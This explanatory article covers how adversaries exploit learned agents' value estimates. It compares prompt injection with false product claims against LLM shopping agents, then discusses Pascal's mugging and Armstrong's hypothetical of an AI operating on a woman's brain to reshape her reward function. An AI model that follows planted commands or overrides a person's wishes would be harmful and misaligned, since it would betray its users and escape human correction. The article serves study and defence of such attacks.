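# Adversarial inputs that exploit learned agents' priors and expected-value decisions

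## What makes an input exploit an agent's estimate of value?

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A learned agent chooses by a rule it acquired in training, not one a programmer wrote by hand. This rule, called the agent's policy, maps what the agent observes to what it does. Examples of learned agents include a neural network that plays Go, a trading program that tuned itself on years of prices, and a language-model agent. A language-model agent is a language model, like those behind chatbots, that uses tools to act for a user, such as a web browser to buy a kettle.

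Learned agents now work among people and programs whose interests differ from those of their users. A seller wants the shopping agent's money, and one trading firm profits when another firm's program misjudges a price. Both can manipulate the agent without breaking into a computer, because they already control part of what it observes. If a seller can make a bad product look valuable, the agent will pick it by following its usual policy. The rule that decision theory recommends shows most clearly where that policy is open to manipulation.

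### The expected-value rule

An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule is to work out this sum for every available action and take the action with the largest. In symbols:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a, e) × V(o)

Here a is the action, o is one of its possible outcomes, V(o) is the value of that outcome, and P(o | a, e) is the probability of that outcome given the action and the evidence e.

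Suppose an item costs $1 and is worth $5 to the buyer if the seller is honest, but nothing if the seller is a cheat. If the probability of honesty is 90%, buying gains 0.9 × $5 − $1 = $3.50 on average and walking away gains nothing, so a buyer who follows the expected-value rule buys. Buying remains the better choice until the probability of honesty falls to 20%, where the average gain is zero.

Few learned agents compute this sum explicitly. A game-playing network may compute a number for each move, while a language model choosing among five kettles may output only the name of one. Each still ranks its options somehow, and its value estimate is the number, explicit or implicit, that it ranks them by.

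An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence at hand, and its posterior is the set it assigns after taking that evidence into account. In a rougher marketplace, where only one seller in ten is honest, buying on the prior alone loses 50 cents on average (0.1 × $5 − $1), so the agent should decline. The agent then sees that a seller has a page of excellent reviews, as do 80% of honest sellers and 10% of dishonest ones. Of every hundred sellers, eight honest ones and nine dishonest ones have such a page, so the posterior probability that this seller is honest is 8/17, or about 47%. Buying now gains $1.35 on average.

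That calculation used the share of sellers who are honest, and the shares of honest and dishonest sellers who have good reviews. These frequencies describe the input distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting. A neural network's prior consists of expectations it learned in training, which nobody can simply look up as they could a table of frequencies. Those expectations fit the input distribution in training, but they may not fit the inputs that someone with a stake in the agent's decision sends later.

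### What an attacker can falsify

A dishonest seller in the rough marketplace faces an agent that will, rightly, refuse him. The formula gives him three places to work.

The man can inflate the payoff. If he persuades the agent that the item would be worth $50, the estimate becomes 0.1 × $50 − $1 = $4, and the agent buys while still 90% sure that he is a cheat. He can also name a larger figure, with no limit set by the calculation. This is the basis of Pascal's mugging, a philosophical thought experiment in which a vast promised reward outweighs a tiny probability.

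He can raise the probability directly when the agent reads it instead of inferring it. If the marketplace displays a "reliability score" that sellers fill in themselves, and the agent accepts a score of 90% at face value, its estimate returns to $3.50.

An adversary can also tamper with the evidence from which the agent infers the payoff or the probability. Suppose dishonest sellers start buying reviews, until 80% of them have an excellent page too. Good reviews now carry no information, so the correct posterior is still the 10% prior. An agent that learned in the earlier marketplace still computes 47%. Its inference is valid, but it relies on an outdated estimate of how often dishonest sellers have excellent pages. That estimate was right during training, but the sellers had an incentive to change the frequency.

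In all three cases the seller has produced an overvalued input, meaning one made or selected so that the agent's value estimate exceeds the option's true value. With the bought reviews, the estimate is $1.35 and the true value is minus 50 cents, so the overvaluation is $1.85. "True value" means the expected value under the correct probabilities, not the outcome of a single purchase. A buyer who is cheated by a 90% honest seller has had bad luck, and nobody has exploited the estimate.

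Overvaluing a bad option changes an agent's choice only if the error is larger than the gap between that option and the best alternative. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* They gave language models sets of options, typically five, with one objectively best, and added text to a weaker option that left its real usefulness for the query unchanged. In a recruitment task with three criteria, when the weaker candidates missed one criterion, a false endorsement from an authority lowered the share of cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the best candidate from 85.0% to 73.5%. When they missed two, the same endorsement had almost no effect (98.5% before, 99.0% after). A model can therefore look immune in a test with easy choices and still be quite steerable when the options are close, as they usually are for a shopper.

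### Injected commands are a different thing

Much of the security literature on language-model agents is about a different attack, prompt injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) attributes it to language models' inability to reliably identify which text has the authority to instruct them. The attacker places an instruction where the model will read it, and the model may follow it. The instruction can be in the user's own message (direct injection) or in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves (indirect injection). An injected command can change what the agent does without changing its estimate of value. For example, an agent could still rank the kettles correctly but buy the wrong one because a line in a product page told it to.

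Researchers who catalogue attacks on agents tend to make this distinction, though their terms vary. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, Google DeepMind's classification of traps for web agents separates instructions hidden in a page's code from emotional or authoritative-sounding content that skews an agent's reasoning. *AgentLSD* (2026), a benchmark that plants traps in the tasks of AI security agents, likewise distinguishes traps meant to replace the agent's objective from those that fabricate evidence or push the agent towards a false hypothesis.

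The two attacks also have different measured effects. In their shopping task, Tang and colleagues added to a weaker product either a command to choose it or a false claim that it had sold in large numbers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the best product, before and after the addition.

| Model | Injected command | False popularity claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 → 88.0 | 89.5 → 71.0 |
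| GPT-4o | 86.0 → 77.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5 → 40.5 | 86.5 → 62.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.5 → 97.0 | 84.0 → 55.5 |

The command barely affected DeepSeek-R1, but the popularity claim lowered its accuracy by 18.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, and the command more than halved its accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy *without* any added text ranged from 72.0% to 94.0% across the conditions of the shopping task, so a shift of a few points means little, though a fall of 28.5 points is harder to attribute to noise. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may well score differently. The figures support the narrower claim that a model's resistance to commands does not predict its resistance to false claims.

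A comparison of two smaller models points the same way. Tang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B beside a version of it trained further to reason step by step. With the command present in the shopping task, the ordinary model chose the best product 8.5% of the time and the reasoning model 45.0%. With the popularity claim present, both stood at 66.5%. This is a single pair of models, but the pattern makes sense. A product description has no business issuing orders, so an agent that reasons about its situation can dismiss the order as out of place. Sales figures do belong in a product description, and genuine ones tell the buyer something. An agent that gives them some weight is not being foolish, and it cannot tell from the page alone that this one is false. (In this experiment, though, the better product met every requirement in the query and the promoted one missed one of them, so the models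 gave the claim more weight than it could bear.)

A perfect barrier between instructions and data would therefore end prompt injection but would not stop inputs that the agent overvalues. The shopping agent has to read the listing as information about the product, and the false claim appears there alongside the true ones.

Some inputs combine a command with a claim about the payoff. *OI-Bench* (2026), a test of multiple-choice answering, adds a fifth option that is unrelated to the question and contains an instruction to select it. Some of these instructions include a promised reward, and others include a threat or an appeal to authority. When a model follows an instruction that promises a reward, its answer does not show whether the command or the promise influenced it.

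### Made inputs, found inputs and Manheim's classification

So far the seller has fabricated something, either by writing a false figure or by buying a review. An attacker can also look for honest inputs that the agent already overvalues. If an agent overvalues one honest listing in a thousand, somebody who can study the agent may find that listing and show it to the agent every time. The listing itself is true, so any deception lies in how often the agent sees it.

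Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, supplied a classification in which both cases have a place. His subject is what goes wrong when several parties each optimise for something in the same environment. An agent suffers a multi-agent failure, in his definition, when it is capable of good outcomes in some circumstances but acts to its own cost because of what others do. Nobody need intend the harm. He lists five modes:

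- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, once drove an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when research groups spend on competing for grants what they could have spent on research.
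- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent who has a model of the victim selects cases in which the victim's own model performs badly.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent manufactures false evidence for the victim, or hides true evidence from it.
- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the computer system on which the victim runs or relies, and changes its reward function, its data or its output.

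Adversarial optimisation and input spoofing are the modes that exploit the victim's value estimate. Manheim illustrates adversarial optimisation with a small model. The victim wants a quantity x to be high but sees only a reading X, which varies around x with a variance that depends on another factor, y. The opponent gains whatever the victim loses, and can see both X and y. It therefore selects cases where y is large, in which a high reading is weak evidence of a high x, and the victim keeps choosing the highest reading it finds. The opponent does this without forging any readings. In another of Manheim's examples, a chess engine learns which openings its opponent plays worst and exploits that weakness using only legal moves.

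Spoofing and filtering both corrupt the evidence, but filtering is harder to notice. In Manheim's example of a rating system, an attacker can spoof by posting false reviews or filter by discouraging the least satisfied customers from writing any. With filtering, every review is sincere, but an agent that treats them as a fair sample still arrives at a wrong posterior. Manheim's definition covers only evidence that enters the victim's *training* data, which is narrower than his examples, because slanted reviews equally mislead an agent that has finished learning.

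Injected commands fit Manheim's scheme less well. Goal co-option is the closest match, since the opponent substitutes his aim for the victim's, but Manheim has in mind an opponent who controls the victim's computer system, and an injected command needs only a web page. He was writing before language models were widely used to act for users. His paper defines these failures and illustrates them with toy models and cases rather than measurements, so it shows that they are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

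Manheim uses two examples from financial markets to distinguish real evidence from false evidence. In momentum ignition, a trader buys or sells to dupe others into joining in, then profits from the price movement they cause. Manheim classes this as adversarial optimisation because the trades really do change the market, and the victims misinterpret the change. If the trader instead posts orders that he means to cancel before anyone can accept them, the apparent demand never existed, and the case is input spoofing. Traders also call this practice spoofing, and it is illegal. *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) describes the usual sequence: the spoofer places a large order without intending to execute it, waits for the price to respond to the apparent supply or demand, cancels the order, and trades in the opposite direction at the better price.

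*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulates a market with 500 agents that bid at random around a private valuation, 500 that trade on the difference between the market price and their own valuation, and ten fast traders that predict short-term price movements from the order book, the public list of waiting offers. Spoofing, which means placing false orders to mislead other traders, was profitable and hurt the ten fast traders. Their losses grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. An agent that ignored the order book could not have been misled by false orders in it, but it would also have missed whatever the honest orders reveal.

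## Why can a vast but improbable promise control an expected-value maximiser?

The dishonest seller who claimed that his item was worth $50 could just as easily have claimed $50 million, so the buyer is safe only if his doubts grow with the claimed value. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, published a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which raises the question of how fast those doubts must grow.

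### The threat and the offer

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and the mugger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

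The victim thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but has no grounds for assigning a probability of exactly zero to his claim. Yudkowsky considers a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by even that probability still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. Many objections to the Wager concern the odd arithmetic of infinity, so they don't apply to the mugger, who promises only finite amounts.

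The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), with an offer instead of a threat and numbers small enough to check. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with double its contents. Pascal places no limit on the value of happy days of life, and counts two as exactly twice as good as one. He refuses, and the mugger offers ten times the contents. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, or 20,000 livres. Pascal answers that a payment of 20,000 livres is much less likely than one of 100, and keeps his wallet.

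The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal for the probability that he both has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

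In the first round, Pascal thought the mugger less likely to keep his word as the offer rose. In the second, he committed himself to one probability for every possible promise, so the mugger could then name a promise large enough to make the deal's expected value favourable. Pascal should have waited to hear the promise, but waiting would have helped only if his probability then fell far enough to offset the promise's size.

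### How fast must the probability fall?

Let N be the promised payoff, c the value the agent gives up by accepting, and p(N) the probability, after hearing the promise, that accepting will bring the payoff. An expected-value maximiser accepts whenever p(N) × N is greater than c. The table shows p(N) × N for three ways p might depend on N.

| Promise N | if p = 1/√N | if p = 1/N | if p = 1/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
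| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |

An agent that assigns probability p = 1/√N to a promised payoff of N becomes more sceptical as the promise grows, but its expected payoff is √N, which has no limit. If the cost is 5, it accepts any promise above 25. Reducing p by a constant factor only raises that threshold. With p = 10⁻¹⁶/√N, the agent refuses until N passes 2.5 × 10³³, a number the mugger can say in a few seconds. If p = 1/N², the expected payoff is 1/N, so the mugger does better with smaller promises. The boundary is p = 1/N, where the expected payoff is the same for every promise.

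Yudkowsky worried that a well-regarded way of assigning priors falls on the wrong side of that boundary. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, each hypothesis is a computer program that generates the agent's observations, and every extra bit in the shortest such program halves the hypothesis's prior. Running time and memory use do not affect the prior. A program that simulates an enormous number of people need not be much longer than one that simulates a few, because it can specify the number briefly.

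The expression 9^9^9^9, for instance, takes seven keystrokes. At roughly eight bits each, they lower the prior by a factor of 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, while the number itself has far more digits than the universe has atoms. Describing the magic powers lowers the prior further, and Yudkowsky grants that a full description would be much longer than the English phrase, but this part of the penalty doesn't grow with the number of victims.

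The mugger can exploit the agent even though its probabilities must add up to one. If N is the size of the largest payoff in existence, the agent cannot give every N a probability of at least 1/N, because those fractions add up to infinity. But it can still give *some* very large numbers a probability far above 1/N, such as a 1 followed by ninety-nine zeros, which has a short description that most hundred-digit numbers lack. The mugger chooses the number, so he can pick one of these exceptions.

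### The St. Petersburg game

Nicolas Bernoulli set the same race between payoffs and probabilities in 1713, in what became known as the St. Petersburg game. A pot starts at $2 and doubles each time a coin lands tails, and at the first heads the player takes the pot. He has one chance in two of $2, one in four of $4, one in eight of $8 and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many endings, so the rule recommends paying any price to play. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that few of us would pay even $25. (Researchers have since asked language models for bids too.)

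Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolas's cousin, proposed in 1738 that a gain means less to someone who is already rich. If the value of money rises only with its logarithm, a player who owns $1,000 should pay at most $10.95. The mathematician Karl Menger later pointed out that faster-growing prizes bring the paradox back. If the logarithm of the prize on round n is 2ⁿ, each round again contributes 1 to the sum. The same method works against any utility function that has no upper limit.

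A more practical reply is that casinos have finite money. A casino with about a billion dollars can pay in full for about thirty rounds, which makes the game worth about $30. Yudkowsky accepts this reply for the casino in the discussion under his post. It is harder to use against the mugger, because he claims to have resources beyond the world the agent knows.

### De Blanc's proof

The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, showed that it arises even without a mugger. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that sends whole numbers to an unknown environment and receives whole numbers back. He asked whether the expected utility of an untried input, meaning its expected value under the agent's utility function, is a definite number.

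His agent gives some positive probability to every computable rule that fits its observations so far. These probabilities may be very small, but a computer program could calculate a positive lower bound for each one. The agent's utilities grow in size without limit, at least as fast as some unbounded function that a program could calculate.

Under these assumptions, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge. De Blanc's proof numbers all computer programs and defines B(x) as the largest output that any of the first x programs produces on the untried input. No computable function stays above B forever. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large as the record. The hypothesis's probability has a computable lower bound, so the record exceeds the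 reciprocal of the probability infinitely often. Each time, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

Such an agent cannot rank any untried action above another. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, because the hypotheses that cause the problem already agree with all the evidence. Among computable utility functions, only bounded ones avoid this problem.

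De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If utilities have no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If they also have no lower limit, it is undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which De Blanc found questionable. He compared it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families, not about the families. An agent that cares about the world directly might avoid the problem, depending on its utility function. He also considered dropping some computable environments from the prior, or using a utility function that no program can compute, but he thought the simplest solution was to bound the utility function.

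No physical agent considers every computable hypothesis, and an agent that considers finitely many always calculates a finite expected utility. But if its utilities are unbounded, the result may depend mostly on which far-fetched hypotheses it considers, and a mugger can add one simply by stating it.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

If an outcome can be worth at most M more than the present state, a promise with probability p of being kept is worth at most p × M. A mugger therefore soon gains nothing by raising the promised amount, N.

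M may have to be very low to protect the agent. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 10¹⁶ of keeping his promise and would lose one happy day by paying, so he refuses only if M is below 10¹⁶ happy days. That is about 330 billion lives of 82 years, or some forty times the world's present population, and might be an acceptable ceiling. But if Pascal gave a more plausible mugger one chance in a million, M would have to be below a million happy days, or about 33 lives. Few people would accept that no outcome could be better than the present by more than that.

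Some readers of Yudkowsky's post suggested milder limits, such as counting identical lives only once, since the number of distinct human beings is finite. Another reader answered that the mugger can restate his threat as an amount of disutility, measured by the agent's own utility function, so only a limit on the whole function stops him.

Razdan raises further objections to bounded utility in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint on the design of AI agents. An AI built to make paperclips might value each additional paperclip with no natural saturation point, and fitting its utility function to the needs of decision theory would be ad hoc. Razdan also suggests that a mugger could get round the bound by promising a longer life or more computing power. That works against a limit on utility per year, but a limit on total utility already covers anything the extra years might bring.

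A bound on utility doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists, either. Suppose pressing a button at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth nothing. All values lie between 0 and 1, yet it is always better to wait one more step, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar case of endless postponement for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans under a Solomonoff-style prior, and avoids the problem by requiring a continuous utility function. In the button example, continuity would require the value of pressing at step t to approach the value of never pressing as t grows.

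### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolas Bernoulli proposed a different solution to his own game, treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived it as "Nicolausian discounting". Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who maximise expected utility in such cases will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason, and that they should therefore set very small probabilities to zero before calculating, whatever is at stake.

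The long-run argument for maximising expected value looks weak here, because it relies on repeating a bet often enough to win sometimes. Pascal would need something like 10¹⁶ muggings for that.

However, ignoring small probabilities requires choosing a threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, because a 56-year-old man ignores his chance of dying within the next day, which was about one in 10,189 according to the mortality tables of the time. With that threshold, the St. Petersburg game is worth $13. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a more principled threshold in an assumption implicit in expected utility theory, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains.

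Risks below the threshold also add up. Someone who accepts a one-in-20,000 chance of death every day, because it is too small to count, has about a 60% chance of dying from it within fifty years. An agent can avoid this by evaluating its whole policy instead of each day separately, but then it needs a rule for where one decision ends and the next begins.

Buffon's threshold protects an agent from exaggerated payoffs, but an adversary can exploit it by splitting a risk into many outcomes that each fall below the threshold. Consider a contract that pays $1 half the time and otherwise costs about $1,000, with the exact amount depending on which of 10,000 equally likely serial numbers comes up. Each losing outcome has a probability of one in 20,000, so an agent that applies the threshold to each outcome separately ignores all of them and signs. Grouping similar losses would prevent this, but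 someone must then decide how similar losses must be to be grouped.

### Making large claims improbable

Another approach changes the prior. Two days after Yudkowsky's post appeared, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment that a random person's claim to control the fate of vast numbers of people should correlate only weakly with the truth. If one person decides what happens to N others who have no such power, then somebody who might be any of them has only about one chance in N of being the decider. A penalty of 1/N exactly offsets the size of the claim, which puts the agent on the boundary in the table above.

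Evidence still affects the agent's decision. If the mugger produces evidence a million times more likely under his story than under the alternatives, the agent acts as though about a million lives were at stake. This is true whether the mugger claims to hold a billion people or 3↑↑↑↑3, so he no longer gains anything by exaggerating.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky described a drawback of penalising the prior probability of vast promises. Suppose a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, and the agent's prior for this is below one in a googolplex. The stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears, but the agent should apparently still disbelieve him. To raise its probability to one half, the agent would need evidence more than a googolplex times likelier if the stranger is honest than if he is not. If the agent thinks it has even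 one chance in ten billion of hallucinating such a sight, seeing it can raise the odds that he is honest by a factor of only about ten billion. The same penalty would make the agent reject good physical evidence that humanity could have enormous numbers of descendants whose existence depends on people alive today.

An agent that follows Hanson responds to such evidence in proportion to its strength. But it would still, oddly, act as if a certain number of lives were at stake while remaining nearly sure that the story is false. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory but had no better candidate than Hanson's penalty combined with a complexity penalty.

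The penalty also depends on how many *people* are affected. Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself, so Pascal would not have to be exceptional among a large number of people. Extending the penalty to days of life would cover this case, but the argument about who holds power over whom would not justify that extension.

A blunter version simply declares that large payoffs are unlikely. In the discussion of his post, Yudkowsky objected that nature has no rule against disasters. The physicists working on the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and could not assume it wouldn't just because the result would be terrible. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* nevertheless argues that the most promising justification for keeping one's wallet is near-certainty that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that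 an agent with such a prior might still accept some long shots, and might later meet evidence that overcomes the penalty.

Balfour (2021), in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, makes that defence harder by giving the mugger no magic. The mugger asks for a pint in a pub and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action affects it, so the victim can hardly dismiss his claims as lies.

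### The equally likely opposite offer

Perhaps the stranger will kill the people only if he *does* get the money. The standard reply to Pascal's Wager is similar, since for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel, and the agent keeps its five dollars.

The decision depends on the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by N. A person can declare them equal, but Yudkowsky asked what a program would do if it calculated them. The two stories differ, so their calculated probabilities would probably differ too, and even a minute difference outweighs everything else once N is large enough. The difference might favour refusing, since a mugger with real magic would hardly need five dollars, as one commenter observed. The agent would then keep its money, but its decision would still depend on a tiny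 difference in probability between two absurd stories, and the next such story might lead it to pay.

The attacker therefore only has to break the tie. Another commenter imagined a mugger whom the victim already knows and who has always kept his word about small things. Anyone can build up such a record with little effort. A policy of paying would also attract more muggers. The agent should count this cost, but it is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑↑3.

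### Accepting fanaticism

Each repair seems to give up something sensible, and some philosophers conclude that the expected-value rule was right. They call this view fanaticism, though not always as a criticism. According to this view, for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, there is a finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the guarantee.

*Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* describes Dyson's Wager, in which a donor can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria or on positronium research with a tiny chance of eventually creating astronomically many happy lives. A fanatic funds the research if the number of lives is large enough.

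Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. An opponent of fanaticism must turn down trades that look attractive, and must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide between them. The opponent's ranking may also depend on remote events that the choice cannot affect. For example, if total value has a ceiling and the ancient Egyptians had wonderful lives, the world's total is already nearer the ceiling and a further gain counts for less, so a donor would need to know how well the Egyptians lived before choosing a charity. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended this argument against objections from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

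In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff over a certain good, though they don't advocate it. Suppose someone exchanges a certain good for a 99% chance of something a million times better, then accepts 99% of that chance for something a million times better again, and so on. Each exchange looks like an improvement. After 3,666 exchanges, the chance of getting anything is below one in 10¹⁶, yet if each exchange really is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the original certain good.

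They call an agent that accepts this reckless and one that refuses timid. The timid agent must stop at some step where no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for losing one per cent of its chances. A bounded utility function makes an agent timid near the function's ceiling, and Nicolausian discounting does so at its threshold. The remaining option is to hold that every step is an improvement but the whole series is not. An agent with such preferences can pay a little for each of a series of exchanges and end up where it started, with less money.

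These arguments treat the probabilities as given, so they leave out a reason for a designer worried about manipulation to prefer timidity. When the person who benefits from the choice also supplies the story, a reckless agent lets him set the stakes. This doesn't answer Wilkinson, who is asking which gamble is better, but it means an agent could agree with him and still have good reason not to act on stories from strangers.

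### An agent with no mugger

In *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* (2017), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a case in which nobody promises anything. An AI tries to learn what a human wants from her behaviour. It models her as a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Different pairs of reward function and planner can fit the same behaviour, because someone who acts strangely may have strange wants or may be pursuing ordinary ones badly.

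Armstrong supposes that the AI could operate on a woman's brain and make her follow any policy it likes, such as never eating. The sensible interpretation is that the surgery overrode her wishes. But her behaviour also fits that of a perfectly rational woman whose reward function favours ordinary life if nobody operates on her and not eating if somebody does. It even fits an override that coincidentally produced what she wanted. A careful Bayesian agent gives both of these unwelcome interpretations a nonzero probability. Let their combined probability be ε.

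The AI can choose which policy to impose, so it looks for the reward function on which it could score highest after surgery. Call that score Ω, and let V be the best score it can expect on her ordinary reward function. In slightly simplified form, it operates if

ε × Ω > V

If V is 100 and ε is one in a million, any permitted reward function that offers more than 100 million is enough to outweigh V. A reward for not eating is a plausible candidate, because an altered person can satisfy that goal almost perfectly, while an unaltered person never fully satisfies a complicated set of human wishes.

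A reader objected that nothing in the example is obviously enormous, since a human has to be able to carry out the policy. But the size of Ω depends on which reward functions the designers allow, and we cannot determine their scale from behaviour alone. Someone who maximises a reward function would act exactly the same way if every score in it were a thousand times larger.

Armstrong suggests putting all the reward functions on a common scale, perhaps by dividing each by the best score attainable on it. He is not sure that doing this once at the start would always work, and repeating it as the AI learns could make its later choices conflict with its earlier plans. A ceiling on each reward function would also limit Ω, but the ceiling has to be low compared with V/ε, and nobody knows in advance how small ε will be.

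### A probability cut-off for AI agents

Razdan treats Pascal's mugging as a security flaw and proposes a defence. Suppose an agent avoids an action because its outcome has negative utility, −L. An attacker promises a reward worth R for performing the action, and the agent assigns the promise a probability p. The action's expected utility is then p × R − L, which is positive whenever R exceeds L/p, so the attacker only has to promise a large enough reward. The attacker can reverse the agent's preference between any two options this way, without ever delivering a reward.

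Razdan's defence is to disregard any outcome whose probability is below a threshold based on the chance that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed. In a well-designed system, that chance might be one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) or less. Razdan argues that if a hypothesis is less likely than a malfunction, a malfunction will always be the better explanation for the apparent evidence. Designers could estimate the threshold from component failure rates and past errors, and add a ceiling on utility and a prior that some offers are malicious. The preprint reports no experiments.

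The 10⁻¹⁰ threshold would protect Bostrom's Pascal, who gives the mugger only a one in 10¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise. But it would not protect an agent with unbounded utilities that put the chance at one in a billion, because the mugger could still name an R more than a billion times L. Razdan calls the ceiling on utility optional, but without it, or a prior that falls fast enough as R grows, the attacker only has to make his story slightly more believable to get past the threshold.

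The argument for the threshold also has a gap. A hand of 13 playing cards is one of about 635 billion, so before the deal each possible hand has a probability of roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹², well below Razdan's example of a failure rate. The player who picks up her cards is still right to believe what she sees, because a malfunction could have shown her any hand and was very unlikely to show her this one. Whether to believe the evidence depends on how well each explanation predicts it, which a low prior alone doesn't settle. Razdan also adopts a rule from the philosopher Nicholas Smith that the threshold may not exceed the probability of the most likely outcome. In the card example, this rule requires a threshold of at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹², while the malfunction argument requires at least 10⁻¹⁰.

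Choosing the failure rate is also difficult, because Razdan counts malicious deception among the failures. In a marketplace where one offer in a hundred fools the agent, the threshold would be 1%, and the agent would ignore many real dangers that are less likely than that. Razdan replies to this kind of worry that most catastrophic risks are much more likely than a realistic failure rate. That may be true if the failures are hardware faults, but not if they include fraud. A committee of agents could lower the rate if its members failed independently, but copies of one model are likely to be fooled by the same lie.

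Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, develops a similar idea without a fixed threshold. In his continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan against future muggings. Learned agents routinely make such mistakes. They have value estimates learned in training, with no explicit list of probabilities to check against a cut-off. If a seller can raise his apparent reliability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, his offer will already be above the cut-off when the agent applies it.

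## How can an attacker use what the agent already believes?

The dishonest sellers who bought good reviews fooled the agent because it still believed that few dishonest sellers had them. A seller who knows about a belief like this can supply evidence the agent already trusts, without having to promise an astronomical payoff.

### When bad sellers get the badge too

Suppose 20% of the sellers in a marketplace are good, and a "trusted seller" badge appears on 90% of the good ones and 5% of the others. Of every hundred sellers, 18 good ones and 4 others have the badge, so a seller with the badge has an 18/22, or 82%, chance of being good. An agent that learned in this marketplace is right to rely on the badge.

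Then the firm behind the badge starts selling it to anyone, and soon 90% of all sellers have one. That makes 18 good sellers and 72 bad ones, so a seller with a badge now has a 20% chance of being good, the same as the prior. An agent that has not noticed the change still computes 82%. If the item is worth $5 from a good seller and nothing from a bad one, the agent will pay up to $4.09 for a purchase worth $1 on average.

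The agent should weigh a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of good sellers who show it divided by the share of bad sellers who do. Here the ratio starts at 90 ÷ 5 = 18 and falls to 1, where the badge carries no information. The badge loses much of its value early. Once 20% of bad sellers have it, a seller with the badge has only a 53% chance of being good, and once half of them have it, the chance is 31%. The sellers have shifted the input distribution, but each badge looks the same as before, so the agent could not detect the problem from a single listing.

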